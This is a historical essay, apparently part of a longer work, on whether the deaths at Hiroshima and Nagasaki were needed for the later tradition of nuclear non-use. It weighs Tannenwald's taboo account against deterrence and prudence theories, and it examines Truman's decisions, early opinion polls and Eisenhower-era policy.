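Tannenwald (2009), in *Hiroshima and the origins of the nuclear taboo*, comes closer to the quotation. She writes that three things drove the early efforts to set nuclear weapons apart: fear of their destructive power, shock and horror at the bombings of Japan, and the moral qualms of leaders, especially Truman. On this account the bombings were one cause among several, which doesn't imply that nothing else could have had the same effect. The quotation has no source, so it can't be used to show that she held that view either.

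### Necessary, sufficient or helpful

If Hiroshima was necessary for non-use, then some government would later have used an atomic bomb in war had nobody died from one in 1945. If it was sufficient, non-use was bound to follow from it, whatever else people did. The phrase "it took Hiroshima" suggests that the bombing was necessary, but people often support this with evidence that the bombings horrified somebody, which doesn't show that Hiroshima was either necessary or sufficient.

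The sufficiency claim is easier to test, because we know what happened after the bombings, and the evidence weighs against it. According to Sagan and Sinclair (2024), 85 per cent of Americans polled in mid-August 1945, just after the two cities were destroyed, approved of the attacks. Approval had fallen to 57 per cent in a 2005 poll and 46 per cent in a 2015 poll, though the wording of the question varied. Tannenwald has suggested that a general loss of legitimacy for nuclear weapons may explain the decline, but Sagan and Sinclair consider that explanation too simplistic.

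The next few years were not much more promising. Tannenwald reports that the only early protests came from pacifists, a few church leaders and some of the atomic scientists. For about five years the American public was not particularly bothered by the bomb. In the spring of 1953 the State Department saw a need to "reduce the moral stigma" attached to atomic weapons, and the Eisenhower administration then spent several years trying to turn the smaller ones into ordinary munitions. The campaign had failed by the end of the decade, but an observer in 1953 could not have been sure that it would. Tannenwald also gives chance a good deal of weight. If Eisenhower had been president before Truman, she thinks, the taboo might have developed quite differently or not at all. On that view, the destruction of the same two cities might not have led to restraint.

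Necessity is harder to test, because nobody can observe a world in which the cities survived. The claim that restraint required Hiroshima also has several versions. One is that people had to die from a nuclear weapon at some point, but not necessarily in 1945 or in war. Another is that they had to die before the weapons became numerous. A third is that non-use was quite possible without such deaths, but less likely. The third version isn't a claim of necessity, although many people who say that it took Hiroshima might accept it if pressed.

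The deaths could also have been indispensable to a moral taboo but not to the bare record of non-use.

### Tannenwald's four pathways

Tannenwald developed the most detailed account of how the taboo arose. She describes four parallel pathways that reinforced each other.

One source of restraint Tannenwald identifies is societal pressure. Campaigners, churches, scientists and international organisations made nuclear weapons a moral issue and pressed governments to change their policies. Some of this plainly grew out of the bombings. In October 1949 citizens of Hiroshima broke the American occupation's rules to hold the first rally that openly demanded the abolition of the atomic bomb. A year later, according to Tannenwald, 500 million people signed the Stockholm appeal, a "ban the bomb" petition started by the communist-led World Peace Council.

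The movement's main achievement, she argues, was to change people's idea of a nuclear weapon from a very large explosive to something more insidious, closer to poison gas or germs. Radiation caused this change. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2015) notes that top American officials in 1945 were thinking mostly of the blast and were unaware of dangers such as radiation poisoning and fallout. A demonstration arranged by those officials would have shown off the blast. The public first saw evidence of the radiation dangers in the sick and dying in Japan.

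Yet the biggest protests were over fallout and came only after the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954. American opinion moved towards a majority against first use of nuclear weapons in the mid-1950s. If the deaths at Hiroshima had been the main cause, the shift would probably have come sooner. Public pressure seems to have required evidence that the weapon harmed people's bodies in ways an ordinary bomb did not. Peacetime testing could provide that evidence, though years later.

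Another pathway is what Tannenwald calls normative power politics, in which a state tries to discredit a weapon because its rival gains more from it. The Soviet Union had a large conventional army and the United States relied heavily on nuclear weapons, so throughout the 1940s and 1950s Moscow proposed banning their use while it built its own. Stalin's government would have had this motive even if no one had died in Japan, but the deaths gave its campaign a receptive audience. During the Korean War, Tannenwald writes, American diplomats heard of complaints from Third World officials that the United States would use nuclear weapons on Asians but not on Europeans. That accusation would have been much weaker if the only atomic explosions had taken place in deserts.

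Of the possible pathways to restraint, the effect on individual leaders depends most on the bomb having had victims. Tannenwald traces Truman's later abhorrence of the weapon to his experience of having used it, and a president who had only watched a test could not have had that experience. But she allows that leaders could reach the same conclusion in other ways. Some decided that nuclear weapons had little military value, and others objected on principles much older than the bomb. In May 1957 the American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, told colleagues that Konrad Adenauer, the West German chancellor, thought the use of such weapons wrong because of his deep religious feelings. On Tannenwald's account, the core of the taboo is the old idea that it is wrong to kill people who are not fighting. The seventy scientists who signed Szilard's petition in July 1945 applied that idea to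 the bomb before it had destroyed a city, though a leader who didn't already share their view might well have needed to see that happen.

Her remaining pathway is repetition. Every time a government gets through a war or a crisis without using nuclear weapons, non-use becomes more of a custom, and people gradually come to feel bound by customs. The reason for not using them doesn't matter, and may be only a shortage of bombs or a lack of preparation. This pathway needs no victims. A demonstration could have given it a better start, since the custom would have begun with the United States declining to use the weapon in the most destructive war in history, rather than with two uses in four days.

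Tannenwald also stresses how atomic weapons were classified. In January 1946, the first resolution of the United Nations General Assembly called for the elimination of atomic weapons and all other weapons "adaptable to mass destruction". Vannevar Bush had drafted this phrase the previous November, and recalled in his memoirs that he had mainly meant biological weapons. In August 1948, a United Nations commission formally defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radiological, biological and lethal chemical weapons. After that, anyone who wanted to treat an atomic bomb as an ordinary bomb had to argue against an official definition.

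A successful demonstration could probably have led to the same classification. Its purpose would have been to convince governments that the weapon was unlike any other, and the Franck committee wanted international negotiations to follow. Of the three motives Tannenwald gives for the early classification, fear of the weapon's power would still have been present if the bomb had been dropped on an island instead of a city, but shock at the bombings would not. Leaders would still have had some qualms, though Truman's would probably not have taken the form they did.

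### Schelling's line, and the tradition of Paul and Sagan

Other theorists manage with less morality, and most of them need fewer victims.

Goddard and Larkin, in *Nuclear Shibboleths*, quote Thomas Schelling's remark that the most spectacular event of the past half century was one that did not occur. Schelling, an economist who spent much of his career on nuclear strategy, was referring to the non-use of nuclear weapons, which he thought of as a convention. Two enemies who want to limit a war but can't negotiate or trust each other need a limit that both will recognise without discussion, which theorists call a focal point. "No nuclear weapons" is such a limit. A rule allowing only small nuclear weapons, and only against troops, wouldn't work because each side will have its own idea of what counts as small, and once somebody has used a small one there is no obvious place to stop. The convention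 therefore covers even a nuclear shell less powerful than a large conventional bomb.

The line between nuclear and conventional weapons can exist without anyone being killed. A chain reaction differs from a chemical explosion, and a physicist could explain the difference to a general without referring to the bombing of Japan. Tannenwald objects that this makes the line look too natural, because people had to draw it and then defend it as weapons designers kept producing smaller devices that blurred it. She is right about the effort involved, but her objection hardly supports the view that Hiroshima was necessary. In 1945 most American leaders saw the atomic attacks as a continuation of the firebombing of Japanese cities, so the bombings themselves did more to blur the distinction than to draw it. A demonstration on an island before foreign witnesses would have made the distinction clear from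 the start.

Schelling's view of "peaceful nuclear explosions", however, suggests that even bloodless explosions could weaken restraint. For years the American government hoped to use such explosions for industrial purposes, but it gave up the programme in 1974, partly because of feasibility and environmental concerns. Schelling thought the decisive argument was that they would accustom the world to the weapon and weaken the belief that nuclear explosions were evil in themselves. One solemn demonstration, coupled with an offer to renounce the bomb, would probably not have had this effect, though a long series of bloodless explosions might have.

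Schelling didn't claim to know where the convention came from. In *Thomas Schelling's Nobel Prize Speech*, he says it is worth examining whether the convention was inevitable, whether it resulted from careful design, and whether luck was involved.

The political scientist T. V. Paul puts more weight on reputation. In *The Tradition of Nonuse of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), he argues that nuclear states hold back in large part because they expect other governments and publics to think badly of a state that uses such a weapon. Leaders who know roughly what a bomb would do to a city can anticipate that reaction without having seen it, as the Franck committee did when it worried about how the allies would regard America. If anything, the experience of 1945 was reassuring to a government that cared about its image, because the United States destroyed two cities without warning and remained the leader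 of a large alliance.

According to Tannenwald's summary, Scott Sagan, who works on nuclear strategy and accidents, thinks leaders have refrained from using nuclear weapons more because of long-term material interests and worries about precedent than because they have absorbed a taboo. A state that uses a nuclear weapon makes it easier for someone else to use one against it later. This reasoning requires a fairly accurate idea of the weapon's effects and some imagination about the future, but no revulsion. Measurements from a test range could supply the knowledge of effects, and the deaths in Japan would at most have made the calculation more vivid.

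Tannenwald answers that leaders spoke of a taboo, in private and in public, and that some of them complained about it. Dulles told the National Security Council in October 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo". People don't usually talk that way about their own prudence, so the remark is good evidence that Dulles felt constrained by other people's moral opinions. It doesn't show that leaders would have used nuclear weapons without those opinions, since a prudent government might have shown the same restraint for its own reasons.

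### Deterrence, and the declining appetite for war

The best-known explanation for why no government has used nuclear weapons since 1945 is deterrence, the theory that a government will not attack first if it expects nuclear retaliation. This requires a second nuclear power that can strike back. It does not depend on the deaths in Japan as long as both sides believe the weapons work, and by the 1950s both had evidence from their own tests.

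But deterrence took time to become mutual. Tannenwald dates American vulnerability to Soviet retaliation from about the late 1950s. Before then the United States had first a monopoly and later an overwhelming advantage, and it still did not use the bomb again. Fear of retaliation also does not explain why Britain used no nuclear weapons against Argentina in 1982, or why the Soviet Union used none as it was losing in Afghanistan. In Vietnam, the United States dropped conventional explosives equivalent to dozens of Hiroshima bombs on a country with no nuclear weapons, but it did not use nuclear weapons itself. Some of these cases came late enough that a settled custom of non-use may explain them. The cases from the first decade are the hardest to explain, because deterrence and custom were both still weak.

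So if restraint ever depended on the deaths at Hiroshima, it was probably between 1945 and the late 1950s. Tannenwald finds that significant inhibitions already existed when the Korean War began in 1950, and she argues that deterrence can't account for them. But the American military also had reasons for caution unrelated to the Japanese victims. That year the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought the stockpile too small to use any of it in Asia, saw few useful targets in Korea, and feared that an indecisive atomic attack would make the weapon less frightening elsewhere.

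John Mueller, another political scientist, argued in *Retreat from Doomsday* (1989) that major war was becoming obsolete among industrialised countries and that nuclear weapons were irrelevant to the change. In the same year, James Lee Ray suggested that a growing moral aversion to war may explain why crises between the great powers ended peacefully. If they are right, it hardly matters whether America bombed a city or an island, because the great powers no longer wanted to fight one another anyway. On this view, the deaths that helped turn them against war were mainly the tens of millions caused by conventional weapons.

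Tannenwald has a good reply to Mueller. The great powers didn't fight each other, but they fought plenty of smaller wars, and an explanation for the absence of a third world war doesn't explain why the United States didn't use nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam. Mueller's argument is still a reason for caution, because some of the restraint that people attribute to Hiroshima may have come from a general exhaustion with war that a demonstration would not have changed.

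### If the first use had come later

The best argument that restraint needed Hiroshima is that some government was going to use the bomb on an enemy sooner or later, because governments usually try their new weapons and a description of the effects rarely stops them. This argument doesn't require anyone to believe that the deaths of 1945 made governments good, since it concerns only when the first use would happen. In 1945 one country had two bombs, and its enemy had none. Ten years later, three countries would have had far more bombs between them, some many times more powerful, and learning the same lesson would have killed many more people.

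The history of weapons gives this some support. Tannenwald observes that a weapon that has proved useful in one war rarely goes unused in the next. Schelling names the first months of the Korean War as the first occasion when the bomb might have been used again. In December 1954, NATO formally adopted the first use of small nuclear weapons as its answer to a Soviet conventional attack, and commanders were free to base their plans on using them promptly. A government that had never seen a victim of the bomb could plausibly have followed such a plan.

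How bad the outcome would have been depends heavily on the date of the first attack. In 1950, the American stockpile was small, the hydrogen bomb did not exist, and the Soviet Union, which had tested its first bomb the year before, had little ability to threaten the United States. A first attack in Korea that year might have killed tens or hundreds of thousands of people, and the world would have drawn its lesson from the destruction of Korean or Chinese cities. That would have been a catastrophe on roughly the scale of 1945, and not obviously a much greater one.

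If no nuclear weapon had been used in war before the 1960s, deterrence would have been working by then with or without Hiroshima, because each superpower could destroy much of the other and its leaders knew this from their own tests. The argument that restraint needed Hiroshima is therefore strongest for a fairly short period, roughly from 1953 to the end of the 1950s. American forces then had plenty of nuclear weapons and a doctrine that favoured using them, and fear of retaliation was still incomplete. A first use during those years could have been far worse than Hiroshima, but the argument depends on such a use having been likely, and the evidence shows only that it was possible.

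The argument also assumes, without support, that Hiroshima stopped later attacks by informing people. It works only if leaders of the 1950s who had read the test reports, but had never heard of a bombed city, would have been significantly more willing to attack than the real leaders were. Perhaps they would have been, but Tannenwald (2018), in *How Strong Is the Nuclear Taboo Today?*, attributes the taboo to revulsion at such destructive weapons, and by 1954 anyone could get a sense of their destructiveness from the hydrogen bomb tests.

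### A precedent for using the bomb

The best reply to the claim that restraint required Hiroshima is that the bombing also set a precedent that encouraged further use. The United States, the most powerful country in the world, had used the weapon on two cities. Japan surrendered within days, most Americans approved, and nobody punished the United States.

The United States Air Force treated the atomic bomb as another weapon. In October 1945 an early study of the bomb's role concluded that it had not changed the basic concept of the strategic air offensive and merely provided an additional weapon. The service's first plans for a future war included dropping atomic bombs on enemy cities, as it had done in Japan. In June 1948, during the Berlin crisis, Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, said that if the United States lost a war because humanitarian concerns had kept it from using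 the bomb, this would be "the greatest disservice to civilization in the history of mankind". Nearly three years after Hiroshima, he evidently knew that its dead had made other people hesitate to use the bomb, and he regarded that hesitation as a danger.

As reports of radiation sickness arrived from Japan, General Groves and the War Department also tried to play them down. Tannenwald thinks they were uneasy about a comparison with poison gas, which Franklin Roosevelt had publicly condemned in 1943. In September 1946 Harvey Bundy, formerly Stimson's assistant, wrote that officials had planned the height of the explosion to limit radioactive poisoning, so that nobody could accuse America of using gas. The historian Barton Bernstein doubts this, because officials had thought little about radioactivity before the attack and chose the height for its effect on buildings. Bundy's note is better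 evidence of what worried officials after the attack than of why they chose the height. People could cite the same victims as evidence that the bomb was a normal weapon or that it was a kind of poison, and for some years it was unclear which view would prevail.

Tannenwald argues that a future nuclear attack by terrorists or an outlaw state could strengthen the taboo, because other governments could treat it as an aberration and recoil from it. She considers deliberate use by a major power such as the United States a hard case, and the effect would depend on the circumstances and on how the rest of the world responded. The comparison with 1945 is imperfect, since she is writing about the breach of an established taboo. But Hiroshima was a deliberate attack by a major power that defended it as a success, so by her criteria it was an unpromising foundation for a prohibition.

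A bloodless demonstration would have removed both influences, the horror and the precedent. It is hard to say which was stronger. The horror seems to have affected a few important people early, above all Truman, and the public more slowly. The precedent shaped military plans almost at once but never led to another attack. I think the most defensible reading of the theories is that Hiroshima deserves limited credit for the restraint that followed. Without the deaths, prudence and later deterrence could still have produced a tradition of non-use. A moral taboo would probably have taken longer to form, and the 1950s would have been more dangerous, though nobody can measure by how much.

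### What the record of non-use can prove

More than eighty years without a nuclear attack can establish little on this question, although many people feel that such a long record must settle it because it can hardly be an accident. A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows why.

Suppose there have been five crises in which a nuclear attack was a serious possibility, perhaps the Korean War, the siege of Dien Bien Phu in 1954, the confrontations over the Taiwan Strait, Cuba in 1962 and the Middle East in 1973. Suppose also that each crisis had the same chance *p* of a nuclear attack, independent of the others. The chance of getting through all five without one is then (1 − *p*)⁵.

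| Chance of use in each crisis | Chance of no use in five crises |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.98⁵ ≈ 90% |
| 10% | 0.90⁵ ≈ 59% |

The inhibition is much stronger in the safer world, where the risk of an attack in each crisis is five times lower, but both worlds will probably have a clean record. The chance of one is about 90 per cent in the safer world and 59 per cent in the other, so a clean record favours the hypothesis that we live in the safer world by only about 1.5 to 1. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely should now give the safer one a probability of about 60 per cent. It would take about 27 such crises without an attack for the record to favour it by 10 to 1.

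Suppose the 2 per cent world is the one in which the cities were bombed, and the 10 per cent world is the one in which America held a demonstration instead. Hiroshima would then not have been necessary for non-use, because 59 out of every 100 histories without it would still have got through the five crises without a nuclear attack. It would still have mattered a great deal, because it would have prevented a later nuclear attack in about 31 of every 100, though someone living through a single history could not tell whether it was one of the 31.

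The assumptions are crude. Crises differ in danger, and leaders who have survived one may behave differently in the next, so the five are not really independent. Better assumptions would change the figures, but every crisis in the record took place after Hiroshima. Even from a very long list of them, we could learn only how safe our own world has been, and nothing about a world in which the bomb had only been demonstrated. To learn whether the deaths of 1945 produced the restraint that followed, one has to look at the reasons leaders gave when they had the weapon and decided against using it.

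## How the deaths in Japan affected presidents and the public

Harry Truman's record offers the best test, of any leader's, of whether the deaths changed anyone's mind. He was president when America destroyed two cities with atomic bombs, and over the next seven years he had several occasions to use more. Diaries, letters and draft speeches record his reactions before and after he learned how many people had died.

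### From the Trinity test to the halt

Truman had read about the bomb before it killed anybody. On 25 April 1945, Stimson and General Groves gave him his first full briefing, which lasted 45 minutes at most. They brought a 23-page report by Groves and a three-page memorandum in which Stimson called the bomb "the most terrible weapon ever known in human history". Groves later recalled that Truman kept interrupting and complained that he didn't like to read papers. On 21 July, at the Potsdam conference, Truman received Groves's account of the Trinity test. He told Stimson it gave him "an entirely new feeling of confidence", and Churchill thought him "a changed man" in his dealings with the Russians. *The Most Awful Responsibility*, Wellerstein's 2025 book on Truman and the bomb, draws on records of these meetings.

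Nobody died in the explosion at Trinity, so Truman's response is about the closest evidence we have of how a bloodless explosion affected an American president. News of the test made him bolder. He had only read about it, and seeing it might have sobered him, but the report was vivid and interested him intensely.

The first news from Hiroshima also delighted Truman. "This is the greatest thing in history!" he said on 6 August. Two days later Stimson showed him an aerial photograph of the ruined city, and American newspapers began to report enormous casualties. On 9 August the *Boston Globe* reported 200,000 dead. The figure was too high because it was based on the assumption that destroying 60 per cent of the city's area had killed 60 per cent of its people.

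The army's strike order of 25 July set no limit on the number of attacks. It provided for further bombs on the listed targets as soon as they were ready, as The President and the Bomb's *Groves to Marshall on third atomic bomb (with reply)* explains. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, Groves told General Marshall that the air force could use the next bomb within about a week. Marshall wrote at the bottom of the memorandum that nobody was to release it over Japan "without express authority from the President". That afternoon Truman told his cabinet that he had given orders to stop the atomic bombing. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, wrote in his diary that Truman found the thought of "wiping out another 100,000 people" too horrible and didn't like the idea of killing "all those kids".

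No other nuclear decision shows the influence of actual victims so clearly. But it was also an easy moment to stop, because Japan had just offered to surrender and the next bomb was not yet ready. The harder test came on 14 August, when Washington was still waiting for Tokyo's final answer. Truman remarked "sadly" to a British diplomat, John Balfour, that he now had no alternative but to order an atomic bomb dropped on Tokyo (Unredacted, *Washington Embassy Telegram 5599 to Foreign Office, 14 August 1945, Top Secret*, 2017). The surrender arrived a few hours later. Without it, Truman might have ordered more killing that week, even though he had been horrified by it the previous Friday.

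Truman's notes for a speech to journalists that December show the same mixture. He called the bomb a force for "the wholesale slaughter of human beings" and wrote of the necessity of "blotting out women and children". He also wrote that the lives of a quarter of a million young Americans were worth "a couple of Japanese cities", and he still thought so. Unredacted points out that a quarter of a million was far above the estimate of about 31,000 that Marshall had given him in June. Truman evidently believed that the bombings were justified and also dreaded having to repeat them, and only the dread would restrain him.

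### Did Truman know that Hiroshima was a city?

Wellerstein's unusual explanation for the change in Truman's tone is that Truman had not understood that the first target was a city. Stimson had fought to spare Kyoto, the old capital, by contrasting it with Hiroshima, and Truman took the contrast too literally. On 25 July he wrote in his journal that the target would be "a purely military one," soldiers and sailors, not women and children.

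On his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, Wellerstein compares this entry with the drafts of Truman's radio address on the evening of 9 August. The second draft called Hiroshima "purely a military base" and said that America had not wanted to destroy women and children in this first attack. The fifth draft still included the word "purely". Stimson showed Truman the photograph between the early drafts and the broadcast, which omitted "purely" and said only that America had wished to avoid killing civilians "insofar as possible".

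Wellerstein says that this reading is not conclusive and that most scholars interpret the journal differently. The edits could also have a more ordinary explanation, since any competent speechwriter would have struck out "purely" once newspapers had reported that most of Hiroshima was destroyed, whatever Truman had believed. The journal is harder to discount, because Truman had no obvious reason to deceive himself in private.

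Ross (2026), in *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility*, summarises the rest of the argument, which is that the bombing of Nagasaki also seems to have surprised Truman, and that his order of 10 August expressed less regret than his first full recognition of what he had authorised. If so, the deaths affected Truman as they did because he learned of them late and felt responsible for them. A better-briefed president might have been less shocked, but he might also have asked more questions in July. Preparations for a demonstration could have forced Truman to consider such questions, since somebody would have had to explain to him why the bomb should be exploded on an island rather than over Hiroshima.

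### Who should hold the bombs

Truman's horror had its most lasting effect on who controlled the weapons. The 1946 law that created the civilian Atomic Energy Commission let the president decide whether to transfer bombs to the armed forces, and in 1947 Truman gave the whole stockpile to the commission. The military spent the following year trying to get it back. The dispute peaked on 21 July 1948, four weeks into the Soviet blockade of Berlin (Wellerstein 2025).

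James Forrestal, the Secretary of Defense, made a reasonable case for military custody of the bombs. He argued that divided control might cause confusion in a surprise attack, and that crews needed to handle a weapon before they used it. The military could also spread the bombs around for quick delivery, and its experience would help designers improve them. David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, replied that the real issue was broad policy, which only the president could decide. Symington then compared the bomb to a product that a manufacturer improves after its salesmen hear customers' complaints. According to Lilienthal, Truman answered, "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon." Truman said it wiped out women, children and unarmed people, so the government had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Two days later he told his cabinet that he had refused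 Forrestal's request.

Lilienthal began dictating his notes, the source of this famous quotation, as soon as he got back to his office and finished them the next morning, as the National Security Archive's copy (1948) shows. He was also a party to the dispute, and Truman had not yet announced his decision. A second, much drier record, the National Security Archive's *Meeting at the White House Atom Bomb Custody* (1948), has Truman saying that responsibility for using the bomb is his and that he proposes to keep it, but does not mention women and children. However, Truman had used the phrase "women and children" in his journal in 1945 and in his notes for the December speech, so Lilienthal probably reported him accurately.

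Earlier that spring Truman had twice told the commissioners that he never wanted to use the bomb again. The second time, in May, he linked this directly to Japan, saying that he had given the order for the others and didn't want to have to do it again, "ever". So the memory of the deaths was clearly on his mind when he decided the custody question, but it was not the only consideration. The commission's formal arguments were mostly technical, because the bombs were still delicate and few soldiers knew how to look after them. A president with no memory of Hiroshima could have turned Forrestal down for those reasons alone.

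Truman did not rule out using the bomb. In September 1948 he gave tacit approval to NSC-30, a policy paper that told the military to plan for atomic war and left the decision to use the bomb to the president. NSC-30 argued that giving Moscow "the slightest reason" to think America might hold back could provoke the aggression that America feared. A few days later Truman told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make such a decision, but that nobody need doubt he would make it if necessary.

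In the same conversation in May, Truman made a remark that agreed with Franck's view. The commissioners had just described three new test explosions in the Pacific, and Truman said he wished he could have seen them. "If we could just have Stalin and his boys see one of these things," he went on, there would be no question of another war. Truman had more reason than anyone to think about the victims, yet he believed, at least in passing, that Soviet leaders could learn the lesson from a test.

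### What Americans told the pollsters

The public learned of the deaths at about the same time as Truman but was much less troubled by them. In a mid-August 1945 poll, 85 per cent approved of the bombings and only 10 per cent disapproved (Gallup, 2005). By then, newspapers had been printing enormous casualty figures for days.

In November *Fortune* magazine put a better question, because one of the possible answers was a demonstration.

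| What America should have done | Share |
|---|---|
| Used no atomic bombs at all | 4.5% |
| Dropped one on an unpopulated region first, and one on a city only if Japan did not surrender | 13.8% |
| Used the two bombs on cities, as it did | 53.5% |
| Quickly used many more before Japan had a chance to surrender | 22.7% |
| Don't know | 5.5% |

Three months after the bombings, more people wished that America had dropped more bombs before the war ended than wished that it had tried a demonstration or used no bombs at all. If knowledge of mass death by itself creates a moral prohibition, there was little sign of one at that point.

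Someone who was glad that the bomb had ended one war could sensibly oppose using it in another. The National WWII Museum's *Should Atomic Bombs Never Be Used as a Weapon?* reports that in an October 1945 poll nearly 70 per cent thought atomic weapons should never be used again. That result depends heavily on how the pollsters phrased the question, though, and people may simply have been hoping for no more wars.

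In December 1945, 83 per cent of Americans saw a very real danger that atomic bombs would kill most of the world's city dwellers in another world war. Compton had expected this sort of fear to make nations accept sacrifices for security. But in October 71 per cent wanted America to keep the secret of the bomb to itself, and only 17 per cent would have put it under the control of the United Nations. Yet when asked how a world organisation could best stop countries from using the bomb, 54 per cent chose a law that forbade every nation, including America, to make one, with a worldwide detective force to ensure obedience. Americans seem to have supported international control as long as pollsters didn't describe it as giving something away.

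Eberhart (1947) reported on longer interviews from June and August 1946, around the time of the first peacetime tests. By then 98 per cent of Americans had heard of the bomb, and almost everyone spoke of its destructiveness. Half said they were not at all worried, and only a quarter admitted to being worried. Most of those who were not worried did not deny the danger, but saw no point in worrying about something they couldn't help, or left it to the government. One man said that he picked apples for a dollar a bushel and asked why he should worry. A third of those interviewed could not say what the United Nations was for.

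The interviews also give a little evidence about how people learned of the bomb's power. Only a third of the public remembered seeing a film or newsreel about the bomb, but those who had seen one tended to say that films gave them the best idea of its power. The organisers of a demonstration could have filmed the explosion, though not the kind of suffering seen in a Hiroshima hospital. Few Americans had seen footage of that suffering anyway.

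### Hersey's survivors

By the summer of 1946, Americans had mostly seen and read about a mushroom cloud, a flattened city and a death toll. The government had discouraged talk of radiation sickness, and the army was sensitive about it. That June the *New Yorker* observed that reports of radiation effects threatened "the humaneness of American methods of warfare", and that the army felt it had to prove the new bombs deserved the same respect as rockets and mines.

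On 31 August 1946 The New Yorker gave a whole issue to John Hersey's "Hiroshima". Hersey, an American war correspondent, had interviewed survivors in the city. He followed six of them through the explosion and the weeks afterwards: a clerk, a tailor's widow, two doctors, a German priest and a Methodist minister. He wrote flatly and hardly argued. Readers who knew that the bomb had killed a vast number of people could now follow individuals as they searched for relatives, treated burns without medicine and fell ill days later for no apparent reason. After a bloodless demonstration, Hersey could have described the explosion but would have had no victims to interview.

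The article's effect is hard to establish. According to the National Security Archive (2005), it made some unsettled readers question the bombings, while church groups and a few commentators, notably the editor Norman Cousins, criticised them openly. Stimson found the criticism troubling enough to answer it in *Harper's*. His reply is good evidence that former officials feared the moral argument, but weak evidence that the argument was winning over the public.

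The polls are little help in judging whether Hersey's article changed opinion of the bombings. Eberhart's interviewers had finished, or nearly finished, before it came out. Gallup asked about approval in August 1945, but the next figure in its published series is from 1990, when approval had fallen to 53 per cent. The article may have contributed to the fall, but so might the Vietnam War, fallout, reconciliation with Japan or the replacement of one generation by another.

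Hersey's article can't explain Truman's views either, since he had stopped the bombing a year before it appeared. Its effect was probably to preserve the victims' experience in a form that people could still read decades later, when campaigners against nuclear weapons wanted evidence. That matters for a taboo that took shape in the 1950s, though it would be difficult to show the article's influence on any particular decision.

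### Korea

The Korean War gave Truman his most serious reason to use the bomb again. In November 1950 the United Nations forces were retreating before Chinese troops, who had entered the war in October. Truman's officials debated whether to attack China with atomic weapons without United Nations approval. Burr and Kimball (2015), in *Seven decades after Hiroshima, is there still a nuclear taboo?*, describe the objection that John Emmerson, a planning adviser at the State Department, sent to Dean Rusk, a senior colleague. Emmerson wrote that an atomic attack would seriously damage America's moral position and that many of the countries that had supported the war would denounce it. He expected revulsion to spread throughout Asia if "the next atomic bomb" fell on an Asian population.

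Much of the argument depends on the word "next." Emmerson may have been horrified himself, but he was predicting how Asian governments and peoples would react to a second Asian target. After a demonstration on an island, an attack on China would still have angered many countries, but they would not have seen it as a second attack on Asians.

Truman also had the practical reasons not to use the bomb that Tannenwald lists, chiefly the shortage of bombs and useful targets. He recoiled from the idea, and Burr and Kimball write that he had come to see the bomb as a weapon of last resort. All these considerations favoured restraint, so no one can tell which was decisive. The shortages might have been enough to stop him without the memory of Hiroshima, or horror and diplomacy might have done so even if bombs and targets had been plentiful.

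The Korean War also weakened the civilian custody of atomic bombs that Truman had defended in 1948. In 1951 he dismissed General Douglas MacArthur, the popular commander in Korea, whose language and conduct had alarmed him, and gave the military custody of a small number of bombs. Wellerstein sees an unspoken bargain in which Truman showed support for the armed forces in exchange for their acceptance of MacArthur's removal. Civilian custody of the whole stockpile had lasted about four years, but the rule that only the president could order an atomic attack survived.

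Wellerstein concludes that Truman may have been the most important anti-nuclear president of the century. Ross admires Wellerstein's book but wishes it had traced Truman's influence through later administrations, since it stops roughly when Truman leaves office. The criticism is fair, because Eisenhower, the next president, began by rejecting most of what Truman believed.

### Eisenhower's bullets

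Dwight Eisenhower, who had commanded the Allied armies in Europe, had early misgivings about the first use of the bomb, according to History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015). As president, he still tried to get nuclear weapons accepted as ordinary weapons. In 1955 he told a news conference that America could use them "just exactly as you would use a bullet or anything else".

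Eisenhower and Dulles believed, or at least claimed, that secret nuclear threats had made China agree to terms in Korea. In 1954 they considered using atomic bombs to relieve the French garrison at Dien Bien Phu in Indochina. They made public threats during the crises over the Taiwan Strait, and in 1958, during the civil war in Lebanon, Eisenhower ordered the largest nuclear alert up to that time. As late as May 1957, Dulles accepted "the ultimate inevitability" that small nuclear weapons would be regarded as conventional.

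Yet Eisenhower never used nuclear weapons, and he began to speak about them differently. During the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958 he kept tight control over them and admitted in a message to the British foreign secretary that with nuclear weapons "you cross a completely different line". Burr and Kimball link the change to the growth of Soviet nuclear forces and to his and Dulles's increasing awareness of the dangers.

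Hiroshima was already ten years in the past when the president made his remark about bullets in 1955, so it can't by itself explain why he thought differently by his remark about the line in 1958. Between the two remarks, Soviet forces had grown, and protests over fallout had spread following the hydrogen bomb tests of 1954. Hiroshima may have made people quicker to protest, and it certainly gave them an example to cite.

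By the 1960s presidents appealed to the record of non-use. In his 1964 campaign Lyndon Johnson said that for "19 perilous years" no nation had used atomic weapons against another. The CIA warned in a study of Vietnam that a nuclear attack would cause revulsion because it would break a 20-year taboo. In 1969 aides to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, drew up plans that included nuclear strikes on two railway lines and three mountain passes, where far fewer people lived than in a city. Nixon dropped the whole escalation plan, partly because he feared the public reaction. By then the number of likely victims seems to have mattered less than the kind of weapon. A custom of non-use can start from any date, and after a demonstration in 1945 Johnson could have said that nobody had ever used the bomb in war.

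### A growing stockpile

None of these presidents let his dislike of using the bomb stop him from building more. On 24 July 1945 Truman's advisers expected three more bombs of the tested design in September and seven or more in December. The Pacific tests of 1948 produced one design with nearly twice the energy of the Trinity bomb and another with one and a half times as much, and both made better use of scarce material. When the commissioners told Truman what this meant for the stockpile, he said that it was enough "to wipe out a good part of the world". He authorised the work anyway, because until America was sure of peace there was "nothing else to do". At the custody meeting two months later Kenneth Royall, the Secretary of the Army, complained that 98 per cent of atomic energy spending went on weapons, which he said made no sense if nobody was going to use them.

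The American arsenal grew from two bombs in early August 1945 to more than 31,000 by the mid-1960s. Truman began this expansion and approved the hydrogen bomb. Lauder, a former American intelligence official and arms control negotiator, reviews Wellerstein's book in *The Burden of the Bomb* and interprets it as showing that Truman helped make non-use the norm even as he expanded the arsenal.

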